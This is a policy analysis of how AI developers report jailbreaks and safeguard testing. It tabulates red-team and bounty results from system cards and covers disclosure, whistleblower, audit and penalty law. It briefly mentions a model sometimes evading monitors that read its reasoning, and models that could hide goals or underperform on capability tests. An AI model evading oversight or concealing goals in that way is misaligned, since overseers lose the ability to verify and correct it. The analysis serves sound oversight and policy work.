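Software companies have dealt with this conflict for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker repairs it, and one or both then publish an advisory. The advisory normally names the affected product, rates the severity and tells users how to protect themselves, but it need not include a working attack.

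Deadlines stop software makers from delaying disclosure forever. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. The public learns that the flaw exists before anyone has repaired it, but the team withholds the technical details.

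The comparison with software vulnerability disclosure has limits. A software maker can usually fix a specific bug, but an AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable. Publication may therefore never happen if it has to wait for a complete fix, and if it follows automatically after 90 days, the developer may have to describe an attack that still works. A developer also cannot add a filter to copies of model weights that people have already downloaded. Software users can protect themselves by installing an update, but the potential victims of a biological weapon cannot. They benefit from disclosure only indirectly, if customers or officials press the developer to do better.

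### What could be public and what belongs with a regulator

Software advisories do show that a company can disclose a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. For a jailbreak, the facts divide roughly as follows:

| Fact about the break | Help to an attacker | Suitable reader |
|---|---|---|
| That it occurred | Little, since attackers already assume that filters can fail | The public |
| How long it took | Some, because it shows which models are easiest to break | The public in broad terms, such as hours, days or weeks; a regulator for exact figures |
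| How much of a domain it opened | Little in general terms, more if the report lists the topics | The public for "one type of question" or "most of the domain"; a regulator for the topics |
| How it was done | A great deal while it still works | A regulator, and developers who can fix the same flaw |

On this division, Alder could publish the following:

> An outside contractor needed several days to find a jailbreak that works across most of the biology topics we block. The jailbreak still works some of the time, so we are withholding the method.

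A customer who read the passage would know to ask Alder for more information or add its own filter, while an attacker would still have to find the jailbreak. Alder would find it hard to justify redacting the passage on public safety grounds, except perhaps for the time. It would have good reason to redact the method. But under the state acts, officials would not see the redacted method either, even though the security argument only justifies keeping it from attackers.

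Experts disagree most about whether developers should disclose weaknesses they can't fully fix. Those who favour openness argue that secrecy removes the pressure to improve, and that other researchers can't test a claim without knowing the attack method. Those who favour secrecy reply that the method may keep working for years, and on several companies' models. Experts also disagree about publishing how long testers took to break the safeguards, because the time depends on who the testers were. A contractor who knows how the filter works may need two days where an outsider would need two months, so the figure could attract attackers without telling customers much about how exposed they are.

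Giving working jailbreaks to a regulator also carries a risk, because an office that collected them from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers. The regulator could reduce that risk by having its experts inspect the details at each developer's premises and keep only a record of what they found.

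## What developers have reported about their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly reported that people got past their safeguards, in reports on models released in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published how long several of the attacks took and what they achieved. OpenAI reported finding and responding to new jailbreaks but gave few details. Both companies' short summaries are more reassuring than the test results they summarize.

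Four documents show the range:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, includes a long section on attacks against the model's cybersecurity filters.
- OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, is a one-page summary for the public.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the full report behind that overview, and came out on the same day.
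- On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives short summaries of its system cards, including those for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Report | Safeguards tested against misuse | Numerical result | Successful attacks disclosed | Conditions of the test | Untested conditions or gaps named | Adequacy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card | Cyber filters | An automated attacker completed 5% of tasks | Yes, by four sets of testers | Staff, contractors, a public bounty and a government institute; effort given for most | Bounty allowed no automated attacks; several tests used a different model | Breaking the filters is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" |
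| OpenAI, Astra overview | Resistance to jailbreaks | None | None | "Offline tests" and jailbreak testing inside and outside the company | None | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than the previous model |
| OpenAI, Astra card | Refusal training, filters and monitoring | The model alone refused 91.5% to 98.3% of attacks, depending on the subject | Yes, but no number or success rate | Attacks written by other AI models; outside testers could see which filter had blocked them | Main jailbreak figures leave out the filters; some details withheld | Safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch" |
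| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 summary | Refusal of harmful coding and computer tasks | Refused 84.3% and 82.6% | Only as the remaining percentages | 61 coding requests, each sent ten times, and 112 computer tasks | Model tested without the product's extra safeguards | For weapons, "safeguards to match" the risk |

### What Anthropic reported about Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version available to the public, has filters for cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, from which Anthropic has removed the relevant filters.

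Someone who gets past the cyber filters therefore gains the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured that advantage in a test on part of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed. Without filters, the new model wrote a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to take control) in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

The filters work in two stages. First, a program called a probe checks the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate AI model. The filters then block or allow the conversation based on both results.

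Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the filters to be perfect, but did expect them to hold up for several days under continuous attack by top experts. That is a standard a reader can check. These are the attacks it reported:

| Who attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty participants | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours in total | Two successes, both on simpler tasks |
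| Private bounty participants | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
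| ALICE, a contractor | Not given | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| An unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single requests, then sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable way to complete long attacks |

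Only two of the bounty's 100,000 attempts succeeded. The attempts took 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. Trajectory Labs worked for days and got through. The bounty therefore shows that a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed, but it provides much less evidence about a patient one.

Anthropic itself identified most of the bounty's weaknesses. Participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter had blocked them. In the public bounty, they attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar filters, rather than Fable 5.

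Anthropic's automated attacker had fewer restrictions. It could go back or start again after being blocked, and split a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might. It completed 73% of the tasks against Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5.

Anthropic's 5% is the share of tasks its attacker could finish after many turns of trying, whereas the imaginary filter's 5% is the share of requests it lets through. Someone who sends Fable 5 fifty requests therefore doesn't have the 92% chance of success they would have against the imaginary filter. But someone who wants help with one of the tasks in the 5% may find that Fable 5's filter hardly gets in the way.

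Anthropic also explained that it accepted the 5% because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so it did not regard the successes as a sign of significant weakness. Outsiders can dispute this judgment only because Anthropic published both the figure and the reason. They could ask, for example, what a criminal could do with the simple tasks.

The Firefox exploit by Trajectory Labs is harder to interpret. The contractor attacked Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, a much weaker model. The same attack could do more damage if it worked on Fable 5. But Anthropic trains a separate probe for each model, so the attack might have failed there.

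The UK AI Security Institute's results are the least favorable to Anthropic. Within a few hours, the institute got harmful answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Whether the filters met Anthropic's standard of "several days" depends on what they were supposed to stop. They failed against single questions in less than a day, but they were still preventing the institute from reliably completing long attacks when Anthropic published the card.

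Anthropic has an argument for judging its filters by long attacks. It believes long tasks make widespread abuse possible, so it gave them more weight when training the filters. But a reader who sees only "extremely difficult" in the executive summary would probably not guess that a government team got its first harmful answers within hours.

The institute also described its findings as interim, said it was changing its attack in a way that might make long attacks succeed, and warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic released the model while the tests continued. It corrected the card on 11 and 25 June, but the changes it listed for those dates do not include a final result from the institute.

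### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote in the overview that offline tests and a rigorous testing programme had shown Astra to be "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

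The overview has no figure for this claim, no description of a successful jailbreak and no condition under which the safeguards might fail. OpenAI found room in the overview for details on other points. To support its claim that Astra misbehaves less often of its own accord, the company cited a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol. It also acknowledged that Astra can sometimes avoid detection by the systems that read its reasoning.

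Readers learn little from a comparison with an older model unless they know how well the older one did. In one test in the full card, Sol refused 5.8% of jailbreaks that asked for high-risk biological help. A new model that refused 12% would have done about twice as well but still failed to refuse 88% of them.

Astra did far better than that. OpenAI collected a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had written, and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help:

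| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI gave two warnings about these figures. First, the attacks were designed to beat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Second, the test covered the model without the filters that protect the public version, so a user would find the public version harder to misuse.

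To check that Astra had not simply memorised the attacks, OpenAI took half of them from an attacker model that had not produced any of Astra's training examples. It also gave a margin of error for each score. For cybersecurity, for example, the true refusal rate probably lies between 88.4% and 94.4%.

These figures describe single attacks, and the chance of a failure rises with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 24% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from the model alone for the high-risk biology requests, and a 59% chance for the cyber requests. OpenAI tested repeated attacks directly by letting attackers adapt over several turns and counting the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. This is one of the most useful tests in the card because it comes close to how a persistent user behaves. OpenAI plotted the results on a chart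 and described them in the text only as an improvement over earlier models.

The card also covers the complete system, with filters on. OpenAI reported that old jailbreaks had not become more effective, but that it had searched for new techniques and found "additional jailbreaks" that got the system to help develop exploits. It then added protections against them.

That disclosure leaves out most of what a customer would want to know. OpenAI did not report how many jailbreaks it found, how long the first one took to find, how many kinds of request they worked on, or how often they still worked after the changes. It did report that one part of the search used about 200,000 hours of processor time. That is a large effort, but a search of that size could have found dozens of jailbreaks early on or only one near the end.

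OpenAI's automated attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind its filters, so an ordinary user might need much longer to find the same weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and wrote that it aims to make them hard to find. But it set no minimum for the effort required, so readers can't check whether it met that aim, as they can with Anthropic's "several days".

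Four private companies also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock more forbidden content and leave the model capable enough to use it. These criteria are a sensible way to rank threats, since a jailbreak that impairs the model's abilities is less dangerous. However, the testers could still have found several weaker jailbreaks that didn't meet them.

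#### Access for vetted users

OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version of Astra with fewer restrictions, called Daybreak Blue, so that they can test their own systems. According to the card, Astra's completion rate on tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit was 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI presented this as good news for defenders, and it probably is. The same figures also show how much protection is lost if a criminal gets hold of an approved account. OpenAI listed stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security, but it did not estimate how often that security would fail.

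#### The report behind the card

OpenAI described its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The internal report contains details that could help attackers, and OpenAI's leaders used it in deciding that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

In this case, a developer withheld information without a redaction. Readers know that a longer report exists and, in general terms, why they can't see it, but not whether the missing parts describe only the attack methods or also how often the attacks worked.

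OpenAI published part of its reasoning. For biological weapons, it worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one safeguard, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help tailored to many steps. It intends refusals, blocks and account bans to make getting that help slow and frustrating. The argument is reasonable, though it would be easier to assess if OpenAI had reported how many harmful answers a typical attacker gets before being banned.

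### Fewer figures on weapons than on hacking

Both companies reported more about attacks on their cyber safeguards than on their biological ones. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 has a separate section on cyber robustness but none on the robustness of the biology filters. Its chapter on chemical and biological risks covers the model's capabilities.

That gap is important because Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its term for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It decided that the model did not reach the next level, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

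In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic reported that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests and that Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. It also wrote that it used filters "designed to detect and block" attempts to get help with weapons. Readers can't tell from that description whether the filters catch half of those attempts or nearly all of them.

Anthropic discusses weapons safeguards in its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's overall risks and is separate from its system cards. One part of the report is about highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known, with a subsection on evidence about how available they are and how Anthropic deals with them. The Transparency Hub also directs readers to the latest Risk Report for more on the safeguards. But a customer who reads only the system card of the model they are buying could easily miss this information.

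A practical reason for the difference is that testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but they can't make a pathogen to find out whether a model's advice was correct. Even describing a failure in detail could be dangerous. But this doesn't explain why a simple refusal rate is missing, since OpenAI published several for biology.

Developers' reports are almost the reverse of what the two state acts require, since the acts clearly cover help with weapons but leave out cyberattacks directed by people. Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers, for models that still need human input to complete large operations. Anthropic's most detailed account of safeguard failures therefore concerns attacks that may largely fall outside the acts. OpenAI, by contrast, believes Astra can carry out serious attacks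 without a person guiding each step.

### What outside testers found

In outside testing of Fable 5, an unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed a new attack and got harmful answers within hours. The two results are compatible because they come from different attacks. A developer that published only the partner's 0% result would have badly misled readers, even though the number was correct.

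Astra's biology safeguards also appear to have done worse in an outside test than in OpenAI's own. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent requests that it believed a safe model should refuse. OpenAI reported that the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means about one in six still got an answer.

OpenAI's own test of severe biology jailbreaks produced a refusal rate of 98.2%, even though it left out the filters and used prompts designed to trick the model. The results probably differ because the two organisations had different standards for which requests the model should refuse. SecureBio set its own standard, while OpenAI trained its model to follow OpenAI's policy. Some of the answers in SecureBio's test may also have been fairly harmless. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers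 a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in how risky they are.

Astra's stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless biology requests in the SecureBio test. Astra answered 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for Sol. If the sample is typical, a researcher with a legitimate question is nearly five times as likely to be refused by Astra as by Sol. The increase in refusals is relevant to whether OpenAI should have pushed the 82.9% higher.

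These tests are more independent than a developer's own, but the developers still had a lot of influence over them because they gave the testers access before release and published the results in their own reports. The UK institute said its testing window was compressed. Anthropic deserves credit for including the institute's findings even though they fit poorly with its summary. OpenAI also published SecureBio's 82.9% figure, but deep in the card, where far fewer people will see it than would in the overview.

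### Why a result for one model may not apply to the next

Developers release new models every few weeks and often change the safeguards too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, for example, it wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. But SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had made its cyber filters less restrictive and expected them to trigger about 85% less often. Users can ask Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, for instance, although Anthropic still blocks requests to write exploits.

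This means the 5% result for Fable 5 may not hold for Opus 5. The filters on Opus 5 are not necessarily 85% weaker, though, since many of the avoided blocks would have stopped legitimate work.

The same problem arises when a developer argues that a new model adds no risk because a stronger one already exists. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to an outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic gave this as its reason for not writing a new Risk Report.

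That argument is incomplete for misuse, because a weaker model can carry more residual risk if many more people can reach it and its safeguards are easier to beat. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, while the public could use Opus 4.8. Twelve days later, in the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker had completed 57% of its cyber tasks against Opus 4.8. The figure was relevant to judging Opus 4.8's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because earlier models could already do those tasks.

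The review argues that Anthropic's reassurance in places "outruns the evidence", but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It mostly concerns the model's behaviour when nobody is trying to misuse it. One criticism more closely related to misuse is that Anthropic did not adequately address the card's finding that the model had become easier to attack when it operates a computer.

OpenAI handled the problem better when it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in September. It added them to the Astra card with their own, lower scores. Luna refused 73.8% of high-risk biology attacks, compared with 97.3% for Astra on the same attacks. OpenAI also warned that some of Luna's better scores might reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Without those figures, customers might have assumed that the whole GPT-6 family was about as hard to jailbreak as Astra.

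Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic's 5% is the share of hacking tasks that an automated attacker completed against a filtered model, while OpenAI's 91.5% is the share of cyber attacks that an unfiltered model refused. These figures can't be used to tell which company's safeguards are stronger. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI system card, the blogger thezvi suggested that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. He called OpenAI's tests for new dangers "pretty thin", although he was writing about dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, not misuse safeguards.

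Shared tests would make comparison easier, but developers could train their models to pass them. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by testing Astra against an attacker that had not been involved in its training. A shared test would need something similar, such as attacks that an outside body keeps secret and replaces regularly.

Summaries can also become less careful from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, opens its executive summary by stating that Fable's added safeguards "prevent" it from performing certain high-risk tasks. Read literally, this rules out a successful jailbreak. The Fable 5 summary similarly stated near its start that the safeguards "block" such tasks, but it added further down the same page that breaking the cyber safeguards was not impossible.

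### Whether the laws made developers more candid

Developers were reporting on their safeguards before SB 53 became law. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, the month before Governor Newsom signed the act. It included a chapter called "Safeguards results" and sections on malicious use of the model for coding and for operating a computer.

The 2026 reports on Fable 5 and Astra contain far more about jailbreaks than the headings of that addendum suggest, but the models had also changed. Anthropic built new cyber filters for Fable 5 because the model was so good at hacking, and then had to show that the filters worked. It might have published the same results without any law. Customers, journalists and rival companies also pressed developers to explain themselves, and the EU's reporting duties began in the same month as the addendum.

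The state acts may instead make it harder for a developer to stop once its framework promises such tests. The reports so far can't show whether this works, because neither company has yet had an obvious reason to return to disclosing less. Better evidence will come when a developer finds an embarrassing weakness shortly before an important launch.

Two companies are also a small sample. Both had published safety reports for years, so they are poor evidence of how the law affects a developer that would rather publish nothing. A fairer test would compare similar companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, since only those above it must summarise their risk assessments. There may be too few frontier developers for that comparison to work.

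Developers may have disclosed more about their safeguards than the public record shows, because their reports to the EU's AI Office are confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU code, so they must describe the limitations of their safeguards to the office and supply the relevant test results. OpenAI may have told the AI Office how often the newly found jailbreaks still worked after the company added protections, and Anthropic may have passed on the UK institute's later findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were more candid with the regulator than their public reports suggest, or whether the AI Office has the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else.

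## Who checks the reports and what happens if they are incomplete

When Alder publishes its transparency report without mentioning the jailbreak, the only people who know about the omission are the employee and the contractor who attacked the filter and the committee that approved the release, all of whom work for Alder. Anyone else can find out only by hearing about it from one of them, seeing the company's files, or breaking the filter again.

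### Employees and contractors

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Alder's own tester probably qualifies, because mass deaths from a weapon built with the model's help would be such an incident. An engineer on another team who reads about the jailbreak in an internal chat may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

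Alder may not stop or punish a covered employee for taking concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that Alder has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

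These conditions are harder to meet when the omission may be lawful. Alder would argue that no clause required it to publish its filter tests. But the employee's reading of the law only has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong, and the report clause is quite ambiguous. An employee at Birch would have a much easier case because Birch has to summarise its safeguard tests.

If Alder fires the tester, the tester has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Alder then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway. A tester who wins can also recover legal fees.

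Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. A complaint about the jailbreak could therefore reach Alder's board within three months. The company would then find it harder to claim good faith if it told the public that nobody had broken the filter.

The contractor found the more serious weakness but has no protection under these rules. The July 2025 text covered contractors and also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety assessors from talking to the authorities. The Legislature removed contractors in September, according to a floor analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 therefore does not stop Alder from binding its contractor to silence, although other laws may limit such a contract.

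New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Illinois passed a similar act in 2026 that does protect covered employees. Like California's existing rules, it requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although the law firm presents the channel as an advance on California's rules.

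EU law protects more people. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers self-employed workers and contractors' staff as well as employees. In limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act, it also protects someone who goes to the press. It's less clear how much it would help a contractor who works in California for a Californian company.

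### Outside evaluators and journalists

An outsider can also find the jailbreak by attacking the filter. Measure 3.5 of the EU code requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its private reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can compare the two versions to measure how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives outsiders such access.

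A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service;
- do not misuse confidential user data;
- do not deliberately endanger public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities.

That policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The code's example of such a case is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A working weapons jailbreak fits that example well, so Alder could probably withhold the method for longer. It would have a weaker case for withholding the fact that an evaluator had bypassed the safeguards.

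Alder writes the selection criteria, though it must publish them, and it doesn't have to provide access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Evaluators also receive the model without the contractor's report, so a jailbreak they find would show that the filter is weak but not that Alder knew. Alder's knowledge matters under the state bans on misleading statements because a developer that didn't know can often rely on the good-faith exception.

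A journalist can test the public version of the model, but needs a leak to learn what Alder's own testers found. Employees who leak take a risk, since SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

The July text of SB 53 would have helped readers judge what outside testers reported. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to publish how much access the testers had before release, for how long, and whether they were independent. Developers would also have had to disclose any limits they placed on the testing or on what testers could tell the public and officials. The statement "Outside testers found no universal jailbreak" is much less reassuring if the testers had two days and Alder could veto their findings. The final act requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved.

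### Whether auditors judge the safeguards

An auditor could read the contractor's report without having to find the jailbreak again. In July 2026, neither California nor New York required an independent audit.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the other two state acts. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

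Published accounts of the act differ on what the auditor has to examine:

- Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". On that description, the auditor might have to decide whether Alder's filter is good enough.
- Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls.
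- Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the act's framework requirements.
- NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

The narrower accounts fit the statute better. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as saying "independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks. The auditor therefore checks whether Alder has a framework that covers the required subjects and whether Alder followed it.

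Alder promised that a committee would review whether its safeguards were adequate. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. The auditor learns from the committee's papers that a universal jailbreak works one time in five. But the committee did review the safeguards, so Alder kept its promise, and the auditor could report substantial compliance without mentioning the jailbreak.

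Suppose instead that Birch promised in its framework not to release a model while any known universal jailbreak worked more than one time in ten. The auditor would have to examine the test results and report a material deviation if Birch released a model with Alder's jailbreak. An Illinois audit can therefore test the quality of a safeguard when the developer has set itself a measurable standard, so a developer that wants an easy audit has a reason not to set one.

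The auditor may not have to check the transparency report either. If the audit covers only the framework section, nobody is specifically responsible for comparing the report on a new model with the developer's files. If the audit is as broad as Skadden describes, the auditor would be responsible for that comparison.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. These officials therefore see no more of the report than the public does. Even if the auditor wrote about the jailbreak, Alder might redact the passage. It would still have to keep the full report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

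Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Alder still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The audits also come late. Alder released its model in March 2027, and the first audit could begin ten months later, when customers may already have moved to a newer model.

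The audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 had similar limits. The bill's July text would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, so restoring the requirement alone would not make anyone judge the safeguards themselves.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Gizmodo described as approved by the AI industry. In the versions that legislators considered in 2025, SB 813 would have offered developers voluntary certification by private bodies, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

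### What testing can verify

Even an auditor ordered to judge the filter might not be able to do so by testing the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can't support the most serious safety claims that laws now rely on.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that testers mostly see the answers a model gives, which is a problem if a law depends on evidence that the model has no hidden goals. A model that conceals such a goal during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind can't tell the two apart. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't repeat the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and concluded that outside verifiers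 lacked the access to check some of the most serious claims.

The argument applies less strongly to misuse safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability and to set bounds on its robustness to specified attacks. A single successful jailbreak proves that a filter has a weakness.

Showing that no jailbreak exists is much harder. If 2,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 0.15% of the time, because a higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success. But this calculation doesn't cover kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

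Hidden behaviour could still affect misuse by distorting capability tests. If a model performs worse in a test on pathogens than it would for a real user, its developer may wrongly decide that it needs no biology filter. The paper isn't entirely clear about how far such tests can be trusted. It lists "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioural tests can't verify, but accepts such tests for narrow limits on capability. The difference may be that a tester can check whether a model fails at one laboratory procedure, but not whether it would fail at every route to a weapon.

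The paper's account of SB 53 is less reliable. It states that the act has no civil penalties, although section 22757.15 provides for them. It also treats the act as requiring developers to show that their models lack hidden goals. The act requires only a summary of the assessments they made, so a developer can comply by honestly reporting modest tests.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. For a claim such as "the model refuses to help with biological weapons", a developer would supply three things:

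1. A probe trained to recognise from the model's internal activity that a request calls for a refusal.
2. An experiment that disables parts of that activity, to find which parts cause the refusal.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced them.

An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure computers and publish the result, whatever it was. According to the paper, probes and smaller experiments are practical for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full method is not yet practical for the largest models.

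Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that a probe might give repeatable results without having found the mechanism that makes the model refuse. They answer that this mistake is less likely with three separate kinds of evidence than with one, and that if the method fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Jailbreaks pose a further difficulty, because a good probe shows that the model usually recognises dangerous requests, but an attacker needs only one that it doesn't recognise.

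An auditor can check whether a report is complete without proof that the model is safe. To find out whether Alder left out a known jailbreak, for example, the auditor needs Alder's test records. The limits of testing are a reason to distrust a claim that safeguards are adequate, and they make an honest list of known failures more valuable.

### What an omission can cost

In California and New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Omitting a limitation, however serious, can lead to a penalty under the acts only if the omission fits one of these categories.

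The maximum penalties look like this for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue:

| Rule | Maximum penalty | For this company | Time it takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, and the Illinois act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $3 million for a later violation | 79 minutes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | $10 million, then $30 million | $30 million for a later violation | 13 hours |
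| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 11 days |

California's maximum penalty was also higher at first, but the September 2025 amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million. Three trade groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The final act has no such period, but the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a clerical error should cost far less than the maximum.

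Neither state act specifies how to count violations. If Alder repeats a misleading sentence in a report, a blog post and an interview, the Attorney General could presumably claim three violations. Even ten violations would cost at most $10 million in California, or 0.05% of the company's revenue.

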